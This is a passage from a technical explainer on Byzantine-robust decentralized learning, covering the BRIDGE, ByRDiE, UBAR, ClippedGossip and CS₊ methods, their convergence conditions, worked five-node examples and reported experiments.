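x(t+1) = Y(t) · x(t) − ρ(t) · G(t)

where Y(t) is a table of weights with one row for each honest node. No weight is negative, and each row adds up to one. Byzantine nodes can influence the weights, but they can't add anything else to the formula.

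This argument does not depend on how E produced 1.15. E may have used a wrong rule, misreported a correct result or suffered a bit flip. It may also have sent B a different value, which would only change B's row. The argument assumes that honest nodes follow their rule exactly, but it assumes nothing about the Byzantine nodes except that there are at most b of them. This is why Yang and Bajwa can define a Byzantine node so broadly.

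With more than one parameter, the mixtures can differ from parameter to parameter. An honest node might take one parameter mainly from B and another mainly from D, and the result may resemble neither model. Each parameter stays within the honest nodes' range, but the model as a whole may not be a mixture of honest models. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) cites a result that guaranteeing a mixture of honest models by repeated exchanges takes at least (d + 2)b + 1 nodes for a model with d parameters. For a million parameters and b = 1, that is 1,000,003 nodes.

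### Reduced graphs and the source component

The mixture argument keeps the honest nodes' values in range, but it doesn't prove that they will agree. Trimming also removes honest values, so information may fail to pass along some links between honest nodes. To allow for this, Yang and Bajwa consider every reduced graph, which they obtain from the network in two steps:

- They remove all Byzantine nodes and their links.
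- They remove up to b further incoming links from each honest node.

The condition is that every reduced graph has a source component of at least b + 1 nodes. A source component is a group of nodes, each of which has a path to every other node in the reduced graph. Information from this group can therefore still reach all the other nodes, whatever the trimming removes.

A fully connected network meets the condition for b Byzantine nodes exactly when n ≥ 3b + 1. If n = 3b, only 2b nodes are honest. They could split into two groups of b, and every node could lose all its incoming links from the other group.

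LeBlanc and colleagues note that in sparser networks, high connectivity, the property that matters for exact agreement, isn't enough when nodes act only on what their neighbours send. For example, a network can consist of two groups of ten honest nodes, each group fully connected, with each node also linked to one partner in the other group. The connectivity is 10, while exact agreement with b = 1 needs only 3. If the left group holds 0 and the right group holds 1, each node on the left receives nine 0s and a single 1, and drops the 1. Each node on the right likewise drops its single 0, so the groups never agree, even though no node is Byzantine.

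Nobody has an efficient way to check the condition for an arbitrary network. Even the five-node network has 256 reduced graphs when E is Byzantine. In random networks, Yang and Bajwa found that the condition often held if every node had more than 2b neighbours, but the example of two groups of ten shows that having that many neighbours doesn't guarantee it.

### What the theorem promises

If the condition holds, multiplying the weight tables Y(t) together over many steps makes the rows of the product the same. Without gradient steps, every honest node would therefore end up with the same mixture of the starting values. Gradient steps push the honest nodes' models apart, but the step size shrinks towards zero, and so does the gap between the models.

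The shared model then moves according to a weighted mixture of the honest gradients, and the Byzantine nodes can influence the weights. This influence does little harm if all honest nodes draw their data from the same source, because each node's gradient then points in roughly the right direction, and so does any mixture of them. Yang and Bajwa conclude that all honest nodes reach consensus on a model. As the number of examples per node grows, this model approaches the best possible one for new data from that source, with probability approaching one.

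The theorem has several limits:

- **Similar data.** If the nodes' data differ, the weights matter, and some honest nodes' data may lose all influence, as in Su and Vaidya's seven-node example.
- **Strongly convex losses.** This excludes neural networks. Yang and Bajwa also assume that the loss never exceeds a fixed limit, which a strongly convex loss can satisfy only over a limited range of models.
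- **No useful forecast of speed.** For the five-node network, the proof multiplies the disagreement by a factor that differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁸⁶⁵, and only once every 1,024 steps. In the example, the gap shrank ninefold in one step.

The benefit of cooperation is also uncertain. Yang and Bajwa express it for ByRDiE as an effective number of examples, which ranges from the number held by a single node, if the mixture gives that node all the weight, to the total held by all honest nodes, if it weights them equally. With 90 honest nodes holding 600 examples each, the effective number is between 600 and 54,000. At 600, a node would learn no more than it could by training alone.

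### The price of assuming the worst

BRIDGE drops 2b of a node's received values for every parameter at every step, whether or not any node is faulty. With 50 neighbours and b = 10, that is 20 values out of 50. A sensor with five neighbours can't set b higher than 2, and with b = 2 it uses only one neighbour's value. If more than b nodes are faulty, the mixture argument fails and the theorem no longer applies.

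He and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on two groups of nodes joined by one link, with no Byzantine nodes. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. The models in one group reached only about 50% accuracy, because its nodes rejected what came over the link as an outlier and never learned the other group's digits. Adding a second link between the groups did not solve the problem on its own.

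BRIDGE also needs an extra rule for missing messages. Line 3 assumes that every neighbour sends a model, and the divisor in line 7 includes all of them. If E is silent and A carries on anyway, A drops 0.9 and 1.2, adds its own 1.0 to the remaining 1.1 and divides by 3. The result, 0.7, is lower than any honest value.

A method can prevent this by setting a deadline and using a substitute for each missing value. Any number will do, because the proof allows a Byzantine neighbour to send any number. If A uses 0 for E's missing value, it drops 0 and 1.2, then averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to get 1.0. The zeros that ruined plain averaging are harmless here as long as each node has at most b neighbours that are silent or send false values. An honest neighbour whose message is late counts toward this limit.

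### Early experiments and a method without a proof

In Yang and Bajwa's 2019 experiments, ten of 100 nodes sent random numbers while the others learned to recognise handwritten digits with a simple classifier. BRIDGE reached 89.3% accuracy and ByRDiE 89.2%. Ordinary decentralized gradient descent reached 89.8% without Byzantine nodes but only 10.3% with them, and a node training alone reached 84.3%. BRIDGE also worked with a small neural network, which the theorem doesn't cover. With one Byzantine node out of ten, its accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 96.2% for ordinary training without faults and 92.3% for a node training alone.

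Random numbers are a weak attack. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* later tested BRIDGE against an attack that hides false models among the honest ones. On small colour photographs, BRIDGE failed to converge when only 10% of the nodes were Byzantine.

The same paper introduced UBAR, which judges whole models instead of trimming each parameter. Each node does the following:

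1. It keeps the neighbours' models that are closest to its own. The number it keeps depends on the expected share of honest neighbours.
2. It tests these models on a random sample of its own data and averages those that do at least as well as its own model. If none do, it takes the best of them.
3. It combines the result with its own model and takes a gradient step.

UBAR withstood all the attacks tested, even when half the nodes were Byzantine. But a node's own data are a fair test of other nodes only if those nodes have similar data. *Basil* reports a test with differing data in which UBAR failed completely against nodes that sent random numbers. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* that UBAR has no proof of convergence.

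### ClippedGossip: limiting each neighbour's pull

He and colleagues' ClippedGossip comes with a proof that allows for differing data and for losses that aren't convex. It uses every neighbour's model but limits how far each one can pull. After its gradient step, node i computes

w_i(t+1) = Σ_j a_ij · [w_i(t) + clip(w_j(t) − w_i(t), τ_i)]

where clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖). A difference no larger than τ stays as it is, and a larger one shrinks to size τ but keeps its direction. The formula shortens the notation slightly: each w on the right is a model after that node's gradient step.

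In the five-node example with τ = 0.2, A's differences from B, C and D are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. If E sends 100, the difference of 99 shrinks to 0.2. A therefore moves by (0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/5 = 0.08 and ends at 1.08, compared with 20.84 under plain averaging.

A fixed limit would still let E cause unlimited damage over time. Suppose A to D all hold 1.0 and E keeps sending 100. Each of the four moves up by 0.2/5 = 0.04 per step, so after 25 steps they are all at 2.0. The limit τ therefore has to shrink as the honest nodes approach agreement.

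He and colleagues prove how much one such step achieves if τ is chosen well. Let S be the average squared distance of the honest models from their mean. After one exchange, the average squared distance from that same mean is at most

(1 − γ + c√δ_max)² · S

Here γ measures how well the honest nodes are connected once the Byzantine nodes are removed. It is 0 if the honest nodes are cut off from one another and 1 if they are fully connected with equal weights. The term 1 − γ is the disagreement that remains after ordinary averaging, and c√δ_max, where c is a positive constant, is the disagreement the Byzantine nodes can add. The proof guarantees progress only if γ is larger than c√δ_max.

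He and colleagues suggest γ = 0.35 and δ = 10% as an example of a safe network. If c were 1, the factor would be (1 − 0.35 + 0.316)² = 0.93, so S would shrink by 7% per step. But if c is above about 1.1, the theorem doesn't guarantee any progress.

In the test with two groups, a second link between them raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. This allows δ_max to be about 3.4 times as large, because the condition depends on γ². He and colleagues therefore recommend adding random links.

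For training, they guarantee that the average squared size of the gradient falls to about

δ_max · ζ²/γ²

where ζ² measures how much the honest nodes' gradients differ. This error disappears if there are no Byzantine nodes or if the honest nodes' gradients are the same. Otherwise it remains, however long the nodes train. A small gradient also shows only that the loss has levelled off, which may happen at a poor model if the loss isn't convex.

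The proof is hard to apply in practice because computing the right τ requires knowing which neighbours are honest, as Gaucher and colleagues point out. The experiments by He and colleagues use a different rule, based on the distances to a node's closest neighbours, and the proof doesn't cover that rule.

### How many Byzantine neighbours a network can tolerate

Gaucher and colleagues (ICML 2025) replaced this rule with one that nodes can compute. In their method, CS₊, each node sets τ to the 2b-th largest of the distances between its model and its neighbours' models. At most b of the 2b largest distances come from Byzantine neighbours, so at least b come from honest ones. A Byzantine neighbour can therefore shift the node's model no further than any of these honest neighbours could without clipping.

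With b = 1, node A's distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 99, so τ is 0.2. As the honest nodes' values get closer together, τ shrinks and E has less influence. If E keeps sending 100 and each node uses equal weights, A to D settle at about 1.11.

Gaucher and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of μ₂, the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network. μ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that has each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every link. In a fully connected network, μ₂ equals h, the number of honest nodes. It is 0.38 for ten nodes in a ring and at most 0.02 for two groups of 100 nodes joined by one link.

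Let b be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours of any honest node, with equal weights on all links. Gaucher and colleagues prove that

- CS₊ brings the honest models closer to their original mean, on average, if 4b < μ₂
- no method can guarantee this for all networks with a given μ₂ if 2b ≥ μ₂

In a fully connected network, CS₊ therefore tolerates Byzantine nodes as long as they make up less than a fifth of all nodes, and the limit for any method is a third. In the five-node example, exactly one fifth of the nodes are Byzantine, so CS₊ worked there without a guarantee. With 100 honest nodes, CS₊ tolerates up to 24 Byzantine nodes, and the limit for any method is 49. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the condition for an earlier method, IOS, would allow only one Byzantine node.

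BRIDGE can reach consensus in a fully connected network with just under a third of the nodes Byzantine, but this is a weaker guarantee. The honest nodes agree on a value within the range of their starting values, but that value may be further from the mean than some of them were at the start.

The guarantee for CS₊ also bounds how fast it works. In a fully connected network, one exchange reduces the average squared distance from the original mean to at most 4b/h of its previous value. With 100 honest nodes and ten Byzantine ones, that is 40%. In sparse networks, repeated exchanges still bring the honest nodes' values closer together, but the Byzantine nodes may shift the mean a little each time. These shifts can add up to more than the original disagreement.

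The upper limit means that μ₂ alone can't justify a better guarantee. Some networks with 2b ≥ μ₂ may still train successfully, and another property of a particular network might justify a better guarantee for it. A version of CS₊ that knew which nodes were honest would close the gap between 4b and 2b, but it is unknown whether any practical method can.

μ₂ describes only the honest part of the network, so the same network may be safe with one placement of Byzantine nodes and unsafe with another. Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that pushes apart the two parts of the network with the weakest links between them. In a test on handwritten digits where μ₂ was 16, it did more damage to ClippedGossip and IOS than older attacks did, while CS₊ still performed well. With μ₂ at 16, the guarantee for CS₊ covers up to three Byzantine neighbours, and the limit for any method is seven.

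### Removing Byzantine nodes instead of tolerating them

With CS₊, as with ClippedGossip, an error remains if the honest nodes' data differ. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid any lasting error by identifying the Byzantine nodes and cutting them off. Their method has three phases:

1. The nodes train for a while with an existing robust method, which brings the honest models close together.
2. Each node splits a reserved part of its data in half, computes a gradient on each half and sends both to its neighbours. The neighbours turn these gradients into a score and stop listening to any node whose score is too high.
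3. The nodes continue with a form of decentralized gradient descent that no longer trims or clips anything.

The score threshold limits the expected share of honest nodes among those cut off. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the honest nodes remain well enough connected to train. The error after K steps then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(hK), even if the loss is not convex. This is the best possible order even without Byzantine nodes.

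This result requires fewer than half the nodes to be Byzantine and all honest nodes to draw their data from the same source. It also relies on a narrower definition of a Byzantine node. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a Byzantine node's data come from a different source than the honest nodes' data, and the check happens only once. A node that sent correct gradients during the check and false models afterwards would be Byzantine under Definition 1 from the first step. But its neighbours would not cut it off, and once they returned to weighted averaging, it could change their models arbitrarily.
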